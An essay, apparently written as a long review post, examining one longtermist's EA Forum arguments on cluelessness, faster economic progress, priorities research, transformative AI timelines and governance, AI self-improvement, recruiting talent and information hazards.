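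With 100 trillion future lives at stake, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves a million lives in expectation. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, it saves 80, and the preprint concludes that some global health charities would then be more cost-effective. But this argument works only if the symmetry is almost perfect. If there is a 50.01 percent chance that the future lives would be good and a 49.99 percent chance that they would be equally bad, they add 200 expected lives to the 80. Unreliable forecasts don't establish that the chances are exactly even, though they are a reason for humility. If the two percentages were reversed, preventing extinction would be harmful in expectation, so Daniel's first exception requires some confidence that the future lives are more likely to be good than bad.

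The second exception seems safer, because a person who doesn't know what to do can save money until someone does. Pablo suggested this in the thread and noted that Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano had suggested it before. The commenter reallyeli replied that saving gives power to future decision-makers, who may make mistakes. They will probably know more, but with more resources they can also do more damage. Milan Griffes added that a growing fund may attract groups with military and political power.

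Both objections can reverse the result. Suppose that the future holders of a fund have a 60 percent chance of doing one unit of good with each dollar and a 40 percent chance of doing one unit of harm. Each dollar they control is worth 0.2 units of good in expectation. If there is also a 20 percent chance that someone hostile seizes the fund and does one unit of harm with each dollar, the expected value falls to 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1, or −0.04. The figures are invented, but they show that saving still requires a judgement about the future. That judgement concerns people and institutions rather than population and technology, and is perhaps easier to make well.

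In June 2023, Vasco Grilo asked whether Daniel still held his view. Daniel said he basically did, and that he knew of no other type of action he would call "robustly positive", at least from a strictly consequentialist perspective. He clarified that he was claiming only that some actions of each type are robustly positive. An attempt to reduce extinction risk can fail or even increase the risk, and people can misuse resources that others gathered for good purposes. He had changed his mind about particular ways of acquiring resources but not about the strategy as a whole.

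These qualifications answer the objections by conceding much of what they claim. They also make the view less useful to a donor, who needs to know whether a particular project is one of the good ones.

### A graded alternative to maximality

The EA Forum returned to the subject in August 2026 with *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, which invited responses to a series of posts by Anthony DiGiovanni. He argues that we are unaware of so many possible consequences that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another. But *Cluelessness* allows that someone could accept much of the argument and still think that saving resources is justified, a position close to Daniel's second exception.

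In *Results* (2026), Aldred and Tremlett report that the event's competition drew 76 essays. The judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, said that the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds. One of the essays, by Magnus Vinding, criticises the maximality rule because a single dissenting probability function can turn a clear preference into no preference. Vinding would let preferences come in degrees. One formula he offers for comparing two actions divides the difference between the midpoints of their expected value ranges by the average width of those ranges.

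In the malaria example, AMF's range runs from −19 to +21, so its midpoint is 1 and half its width is 20. Make-A-Wish is worth zero. The formula gives 1/20, a very slight preference for AMF. Jesse Clifton, another judge, objected that the edges of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy. If the lowest reasonable value of *p* is 39 percent instead of 40, AMF's range begins at −21 and the preference disappears. Vinding's approach may do better where the midpoints are further apart. The strategies he suggests include gathering flexible resources and doing more research.

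*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, also from that week, proposes that actions which look good in the short run are more likely than not to be good in the long run. This would give a consequentialist a more direct reason to prefer AMF's bed nets, contrary to what Daniel claimed in 2019. A commenter replied that humans currently harm vast numbers of farmed animals, so the principle might favour human extinction if applied consistently. The principle may still be a sensible default, but it doesn't remove the need to weigh conflicting effects.

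### Faster progress

Besides saving lives, another candidate for a robustly positive action is speeding up economic and scientific progress, which has done so much good in the past. In the 2021 post, Daniel writes that longtermists and the progress studies movement agree about how much the Industrial Revolution improved human lives. But progress studies writers mostly fear that growth will stop, while longtermists worry more that it will produce new dangers comparable to the hydrogen bomb. Longtermists therefore favour "differential progress", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

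Near the top of the post, Daniel linked to a reply from a member of the progress studies community he identifies only as Tony. Jason Crawford, who writes about progress, called Daniel's description good. Crawford's *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (2021) compares humanity to people in a car. Longtermists want a better grip on the steering wheel before anyone accelerates, while progress studies writers think the car is already slowing down and want to get it moving again.

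Crawford said that he too wanted civilisation to last for billions of years, but that he cared about the growth rate. Daniel answered that the importance of the growth rate depends on how long civilisation lasts. Over 500 years, an economy doubles about 21 times if it grows 3 percent a year and about 14 times if it grows 2 percent, so the faster-growing economy ends up roughly 100 times larger. This would be an enormous gain if civilisation then ended.

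The economy can't keep growing at its current rate for long on a cosmic scale. Daniel quotes a calculation by Hanson in which ten thousand years of growth at that rate would multiply the economy by 10^200. There are only about 10^70 atoms within a million light years, so each atom would have to support an economy equivalent to 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Expanding into space doesn't help enough, because the volume a civilisation can reach grows only with the cube of time. Faster growth today therefore mostly brings forward a limit that a surviving civilisation would reach anyway, and even a tiny change in the chance of survival matters more.

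Crawford didn't trust anyone to extrapolate that far, and suggested that value might come from how matter is arranged rather than how much of it there is. Daniel granted some uncertainty, but thought anything valuable probably requires information processing, which also has physical limits. He suspected their real disagreement was about whether enough people can do enough to reduce extinction risk. Crawford thought it much more obvious that people could raise growth by a percentage point or two than that they could prevent an AI catastrophe. Rohin Shah replied that nobody can run experiments on the whole world economy either, so both projects must rely on indirect evidence.

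Growth could still pass Daniel's test if it reliably made extinction less likely. Crawford argued that more knowledge and wealth may be the best protection, and long stagnation is also dangerous. But growth also makes dangerous technologies arrive sooner, and a commenter on Crawford's post said the overall effect on existential risk was hard to determine. Another argued that only a small share of general growth goes to either the most harmful activities or preventing disasters, so targeted work has more leverage.

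This is a reason to give general progress lower priority, not to oppose it. Differential progress is also hard to put into practice. Peter Hartree, commenting on Daniel's post, thought that ideas about which fields to speed up or slow down were still quite speculative.

### More priorities research

Research might help people find out which actions are robustly positive. In *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research* (August 2020), Daniel asked the Forum what major insights this research had produced since 2015. He set a high bar, with examples of earlier insights that included longtermism itself and the claim that humanity faces more extinction risk from its own activities than from nature.

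Tobias Baumann thought that nothing since 2015 had met the bar, but that many smaller insights and refinements had been valuable. He gave the example of patient philanthropy, the idea of investing money to do more good later. He considered it important but not new, since Benjamin Franklin arguably practiced it in 1790. Lukas Gloor proposed work on the long-term risks from malevolent people and on peaceful bargaining. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that people today should give extra attention to risks that might arrive unexpectedly early, because only they will be able to deal with them.

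In November Daniel agreed that no single insight had been both major and novel. He instead listed three broader developments: better theory about patient philanthropy, less emphasis on a very short list of top causes, and more varied concerns about AI. When someone proposed Greaves's work on cluelessness, he called it major but not novel, because Brian Tomasik had discussed the basic problem in 2013.

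Daniel took the lack of major insights as slight evidence against the value of more research, though he said he could easily be persuaded that he had expected too much. Schubert thought it more likely that the early researchers had been good and had found the main insights quickly. MichaelA suggested that the researchers had less training than those in most academic fields. Better training would help if MichaelA is right, but not if the main insights have already been found.

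Daniel proposed dividing the work into smaller questions. He would prefer ten thorough studies of different subquestions to ten shallow answers to one large question, even if eight of the ten proved useless, because other researchers could build on the remaining two. A paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner on existential risk and economic growth hadn't changed his overall view on whether faster growth is good, but he thought that 10 to 100 papers like it would put him in a great position to revise that view. So he seems to have considered the question answerable in principle, although he has not listed research among the actions he considers robustly positive.

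A later Forum post asked whether longtermist ideas are getting harder to find. Its author had read much of an academic collection, *Essays on Longtermism*, and found surprisingly little that was both new and important enough to change what a large funder should do. The author thought the most likely explanation was that such books exist to give a field academic credibility. A commenter agreed that ideas had become harder to find since about 2017, but doubted that the collection was much evidence of this, because new, plausible and important arguments are harder to produce when they must also satisfy academic publishers.

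## Whether to bet on AI, and how to work on it

### The 20 percent and the 40 percent

In a summary of his views on AI risk, Daniel put the chance of transformative AI this century at about 20 percent. If it did come this century, he thought there was about a 40 percent chance that it would be "our best lever for influencing the long-term future". He posted the summary among his quick takes, a page he opened on 13 December 2019, so it dates from then or later.

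Together, the estimates imply about an 8 percent chance (0.2 × 0.4) that TAI arrives this century and is also the best lever. Daniel still called it "worth betting on". Suppose the best alternative reliably does one unit of good, and AI work does good only in that 8 percent of cases. AI work then has to do 12.5 units of good in those cases to break even. Being the best lever doesn't guarantee this, because the best lever might be only slightly better than the second best.

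Daniel doesn't estimate the payoff, but his other views help explain the bet. An event on the scale of the Industrial Revolution could have a very large payoff. He also knew of few other actions he trusted to improve the long-run future, so the reliable alternative in this example may not exist.

His main reasons for taking TAI seriously come from what forecasters call the outside view, which relies on trends and track records instead of a detailed theory of how AI will develop. Daniel gives four:

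1. People have automated more and more tasks, at falling cost. He knew of no convincing argument for being highly confident that this will stop short of full automation, when AI can do every task more cheaply than people. Anyone who found such an argument would have had some incentive to publish it.
2. Extrapolated trends and surveys of experts suggest that full automation might come this century. He considered each of these weak evidence, but they are independent of each other.
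3. Some economic models predict much faster growth after full automation, and growth was arguably the main way the Industrial Revolution changed people's welfare.
4. Growth has sped up over the very long run, so another acceleration this century would fit the historical pattern.

The third reason connects automation to the definition of TAI. Adding machines to an economy normally brings diminishing returns, because there are only so many workers to use them. If machines can do all the work, owners can add workers by spending profits on more machines. Suppose every $100 of machines produces $50 of output a year and the owners reinvest 30 percent of it. The stock of machines and its output then grow by 15 percent a year, before wear and tear. But Daniel says the models predict such growth only "under some assumptions", which matters because even a few essential tasks that still need people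 can hold back the rest of the economy.

He concluded that TAI this century was not "wildly implausible". That is a modest conclusion, and he thought he was less confident than the typical longtermist about each of these claims:

- Uninterrupted technological progress would eventually lead to TAI.
- TAI will happen this century.
- People can already foresee some specific way of making its effects better.
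- If all of that is true, shaping TAI is the most cost-effective way to improve the long-term future.

Small differences in confidence compound over four claims. Someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up at 41 percent for all four, compared with 13 percent for someone who gives each one 60 percent. Daniel guessed that he and his peers differed partly because they started from different assumptions. He had also often found specific arguments about TAI less convincing than he expected, including some by staff at the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy.

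Other people had doubts too. Ben Garfinkel wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he and many others in the community had become more sceptical of the classic arguments about AI risk over the previous two or three years. He thought one influence was a 2018 post in which Paul Christiano argued against a "fast takeoff", a very rapid jump in AI capabilities. But someone can reject the classic arguments and still expect TAI soon.

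One commenter was "really surprised" by the 20 percent figure and asked why Daniel found inside-view arguments, the kind based on how AI works, less convincing. The commenter had been impressed by recent successes in deep learning and growing knowledge of the algorithms behind human thought. Sceptics had published lists of capacities AI lacked, but the commenter replied that researchers were already making progress on many of them. This is a good objection to a low estimate for a whole century, since a missing capacity supports such an estimate only if AI continues to lack it for decades. Daniel doesn't appear to have answered.

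AI has since come much closer to full automation. When Daniel wrote the summary, most AI systems were good at a single narrow task. Today's systems can write working software, answer questions on almost any subject and carry out long projects with little supervision. They still can't do every job as well and as cheaply as people, but more than 70 years of the century remain, and 20 percent now looks far too low.

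Daniel doesn't appear to have published a newer estimate. He now works on a team that prepares for early TAI, but that doesn't imply a particular estimate, because such preparation can be worthwhile even if early TAI is fairly unlikely.

### The epistemic rent

In 2017 Daniel favoured work on AI because AI could affect both whether humanity survives and how much suffering the future contains. The later summary gives an argument for this work that doesn't depend on any particular danger. Daniel thought increasing the relative influence of longtermists was one of the very few strategies people had good reason to consider positive overall, and that shaping transformative AI was an especially powerful way to do it. The main mechanism was an "epistemic rent", the advantage people gain by anticipating transformative AI before others do.

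In economics, a rent is income from owning something scarce. For example, someone who correctly guesses a railway's route can buy land along it cheaply and profit when the trains arrive. Similarly, someone who studies AI policy while few people care about it may become an adviser when governments suddenly need one. Daniel considered this argument for working on AI much more robust than any particular story about how AI could cause a global catastrophe, even a broad version of the problem of giving AI the right values. The adviser could still help if the danger turned out to be a war over AI instead of a misaligned system.

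The argument also works if TAI is unlikely. A person who gives it a 20 percent chance is well ahead of a government that ignores it. But this advantage shrinks as other people start to take TAI seriously. Someone who begins studying AI policy after every large government has taken an interest gains much less than someone who began ten years earlier, so the argument was stronger when Daniel made it than it is now.

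It also has the same problems as acquiring resources in general, since people can misuse influence as easily as money. Building AI is an especially quick way to gain influence over it, but doing so may bring the danger closer. So the argument can justify preparing for TAI before people know exactly what will go wrong, but they still have to work that out eventually.

### Whether AI could easily improve itself

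How much time people would have to use that influence depends partly on whether AI can rapidly improve itself. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, discusses the classic version of this idea. In that version, a "seed AI" slightly more capable than people designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until the AIs are far more intelligent than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term in 1998, writes that he had since come to see self-improvement as only one part of the broader question of how an AI's power grows with more resources and further optimisation. Go-playing programs had recently improved very fast without anything like a seed AI.

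Daniel criticises one argument for rapid AI self-improvement, though he wasn't sure anyone had ever made it. The argument is that editing code is much easier than brain surgery, so an advanced AI will be able to improve itself much more easily than people can improve themselves. He replies that code is easy to edit because today's programs are so simple compared with human minds. Physically, rearranging matter on a hard disk may be no easier than rearranging it in a brain. Programmers can edit code because they have invented languages that let them work with ideas they understand instead of electrical charges. They could probably invent those languages only because the programs were simple.

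For example, a programmer can change the tax rate in a payroll program by editing one line. A large neural network that has learned about taxes has no such line, and its knowledge may be spread over millions of numbers. Like a brain surgeon, an AI editing its own mind would be working on something roughly as complicated as itself.

A commenter suggested comparing AI, ordinary code and brains on separate dimensions, such as size, how easy they are to understand and how easy they are to copy. An AI might be as big as a brain but easier to understand, because people chose its design and training objective. Daniel answered that this knowledge may be too far removed from the AI's thinking. People know a good deal about how genes and education affect children, but they can't use that knowledge to make a specific change to an adult's brain.

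He agreed that copying was a real difference. At first he thought it would lead to something more like a "sudden population explosion" than self-improvement. But copies also allow many experiments to run at once. A commenter added that an AI could tweak the settings of its training process without understanding the result. People can try something similar by changing how they educate children, but they may have to wait 20 years to see whether it worked.

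If an AI needs two weeks to test a change and can run 100 tests at once, it can complete about 52,000 tests in the 20 years that a single education experiment takes. Daniel called this a fair point and said that the argument then seemed to rest on how quickly feedback arrives. He thought it could still fail if AI thinking is even harder to interpret than human thinking, or if some abilities can be tested only through slow interactions with the real world. If each test takes a year, the same AI completes only 2,000 in 20 years.

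Current AI research supports both sides of the exchange. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large model works, as Daniel's argument implies. But AI systems already write code and run experiments for the researchers who build their successors, and this doesn't require a full explanation. His rebuttal therefore gives little reason to expect slow progress.

### Changing institutions or the people in them

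In his summary, Daniel writes that the value of transformative AI depends on what the technology can do and on the incentives of the people and organisations competing over it. Policy could improve safety research, and it could also change the rules of that competition.

In his notes on AI governance, Daniel considers a future in which companies such as OpenAI or DeepMind build transformative AI, and distinguishes two ways to influence what happens. One is to change the "structure" of decisions, such as whether a lab is a nonprofit or a publicly traded company, or who votes on how to distribute enormous profits from AI. The other is to change their "content", for example by making sure that a chief executive or her advisers care about the long-term future.

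Daniel understood the appeal of working on content, which is arguably easier. But he thought some effective altruists, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area, focused on it for reasons that seemed "ahistoric or otherwise dubious". A company can quickly replace a thoughtful chief executive, while a voting rule may last for decades. Good rules also need people willing to follow them, so neither approach is enough alone.

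He thought people with no ties to the main AI companies were better placed to find out whether structural strategies could work. They might also need to be different from the typical recruit, who had become excited about AI through Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. He therefore favoured more academic research in fields relevant to policy.

The same concern explains his reaction to a critical article about OpenAI by Karen Hao in *MIT Technology Review*. Some effective altruists called it a "hit piece". Daniel thought it was one-sided in places, but he also thought the world would be better with more reporting like it. He didn't believe well-meaning, intelligent people at key institutions could be relied on to produce good outcomes, however exceptional they were. He wanted checks and balances, competition and independent scrutiny, and the press was one of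 the few sources of outside scrutiny for nonprofits.

He was less sure about this particular article, which might crowd out better reporting or punish organisations for trying to do good. He later added that he had become less confident that Hao had written in good faith, because people outside the movement had also told him she seemed to have decided on a negative verdict in advance. This weakens his defence of the article but not his argument for scrutiny. He suggested that readers who disliked the article should think "it would be good if we had better reporting" as readily as they think OpenAI should have handled its communications better.

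### Working inside or outside key organisations

Daniel was sure that a significant share of people working on AI governance should work directly with key organisations. He left open whether nearly all of them should, or whether some should stay independent, for instance in universities.

Daniel considered that incentives might distort insiders' research and advice. He compared their situation to that of someone in the 1800s who worried about British rule in India and wondered whether to join the colonial administration, or someone today who wants to limit the damage from fossil fuels and wonders whether to join an oil company. He thought the stereotypical left-wing answer to such questions was too confident a "no", and that effective altruists were too confident in answering "yes" for AI.

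He worried less about obvious villains than about sincere people who wrongly conclude that, because they mean well and understand the situation best, they should keep as much control as possible. He allowed that people who reason this way would sometimes be right, but thought that both they and outsiders would find it hard to spot the cases where they were wrong.

This warning also applies to the epistemic rent. Longtermists who seek influence because they foresaw TAI and want to help everyone make the same two claims, that they know more than others and that they mean well. They may be right, but relying on these claims gives them a strong reason to accept outside checks on how they use that influence.

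Daniel also considered how much new theory AI governance needs. Governments have reportedly used abstract economic work on auctions to sell telecommunications licences, and the economists needed little experience of government or telephone companies. Daniel hadn't checked this example, and suspected that AI governance needed very little theory of this kind. If so, the case for working inside is stronger, because trusted contacts are mainly useful for applying existing ideas.

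If TAI came within 10 to 20 years, he expected most of the work to resemble ordinary policy and business strategy. He ranked the experience that would best prepare someone for it:

1. Working on OpenAI's policy team.
2. Helping Facebook avoid a government break-up.
3. Planning strategy for an American tobacco company.
4. Planning strategy for a company abroad that faces little regulation.
5. Modelling AI races with academic game theory.

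He admitted that this was probably too pessimistic about academia. His evidence for the pessimism was that one rarely hears of a politician or chief executive succeeding because of an idea from theoretical research. That isn't very strong evidence, since people often use ideas without knowing where they came from.

Academia looks much better if TAI is 50 years away. Daniel thought such long timelines were more likely, though people today would have less influence over how those scenarios turn out. He expected almost nobody to remember discussions on the EA Forum or in OpenAI's policy team by then, but scholars might still read papers by Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, or by his students and their students. Universities also have a better record than effective altruism of making progress through many small contributions.

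This argument about the distant future is weaker now because AI has advanced so quickly. But the argument for keeping some researchers independent is as strong as before, since distorted incentives are at least as dangerous when there is little time to correct mistakes.

### Whether longtermism lacks "great people"

Someone influential in effective altruism had told Daniel that the movement needed more "great people" because nobody in it had enough innate talent for many valuable tasks. Daniel found this so implausible that he thought he had probably misunderstood. He expected most such tasks to be either impossible for anyone or within reach of people whom organisations had failed to identify or train. Managers of a fast-growing organisation constantly see things going wrong and naturally wish for brilliant recruits, but they may really want someone as good as their best engineer who needs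 none of their time.

Buck, a commenter who then worked at MIRI, disagreed and gave examples. Evan Hubinger had led the writing of the AI safety paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* during a summer internship there, and MIRI had hired an unusually good programmer straight from university. Buck doubted that many equally able people had gone unnoticed, because people like Hubinger think about problems in their own time and post the results online.

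Daniel could immediately think of about five people who might be great at one of these jobs. He later explained that he meant people worth at least one to ten hours of investigation, and that perhaps 5 to 50 percent of them would suit the work. For five people, that implies 0.25 to 2.5 suitable candidates on average, so his estimate does not settle the matter.

Daniel's better reply was that Buck's method of finding talent depends on people's beliefs as well as their ability. It would miss someone as able as Hubinger who sees no point in publishing ideas online. Daniel also counted himself among the people who might be able to do MIRI's programming but either didn't want to or didn't think it valuable.

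He then proposed asking, more precisely, whether the next unit of effort should go to recruiting people with high potential or to improving the environment of those already in the movement. His answer was closer to Buck's view. For MIRI programmers, he thought recruiting might well be the better choice, because it is easier to interest new people than to change the minds of capable people who have already declined.

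Another commenter said the original claim was most clearly true of coming up with important new ideas, which few people do well and which is hard to teach. Daniel mostly agreed, but he wasn't sure that finding people who can do this was better than developing known ideas or gaining influence over AI. He guessed most highly valuable contributions required a senior position in a government or a laboratory. The commenter answered that people often earn such influence through original work, as the AI researcher Stuart Russell did. If so, talent and influence are harder to separate than Daniel's comparison suggests.

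### Hazardous information

Daniel applied his preference for structure to information hazards, which are true information that could do harm if it spread. He often saw researchers agonise over whether to publish something or even which words to use. He accepted that this could be important, particularly in biology, but thought many of their fears were far-fetched. For example, he thought the United States government wouldn't start a project to build human-level AI just because someone without a large audience posted a thought on LessWrong.

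He suggested starting from the harm and working backwards. Someone worried about such a government project could study how information reaches senior officials, or what makes journalists and academics take up an idea. They could also estimate how much hazardous material people are likely to publish under current incentives, and through which channels. He expected the answers to point towards policies instead of individual caution.

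This would probably be a better use of a research group's time than debating every blog post. But until someone designs those policies, a researcher with a risky draft still has to decide whether to publish it. A short delay usually does little harm, and a published idea is hard to withdraw. Daniel's approach could eventually give her better rules for deciding, or someone qualified to ask.
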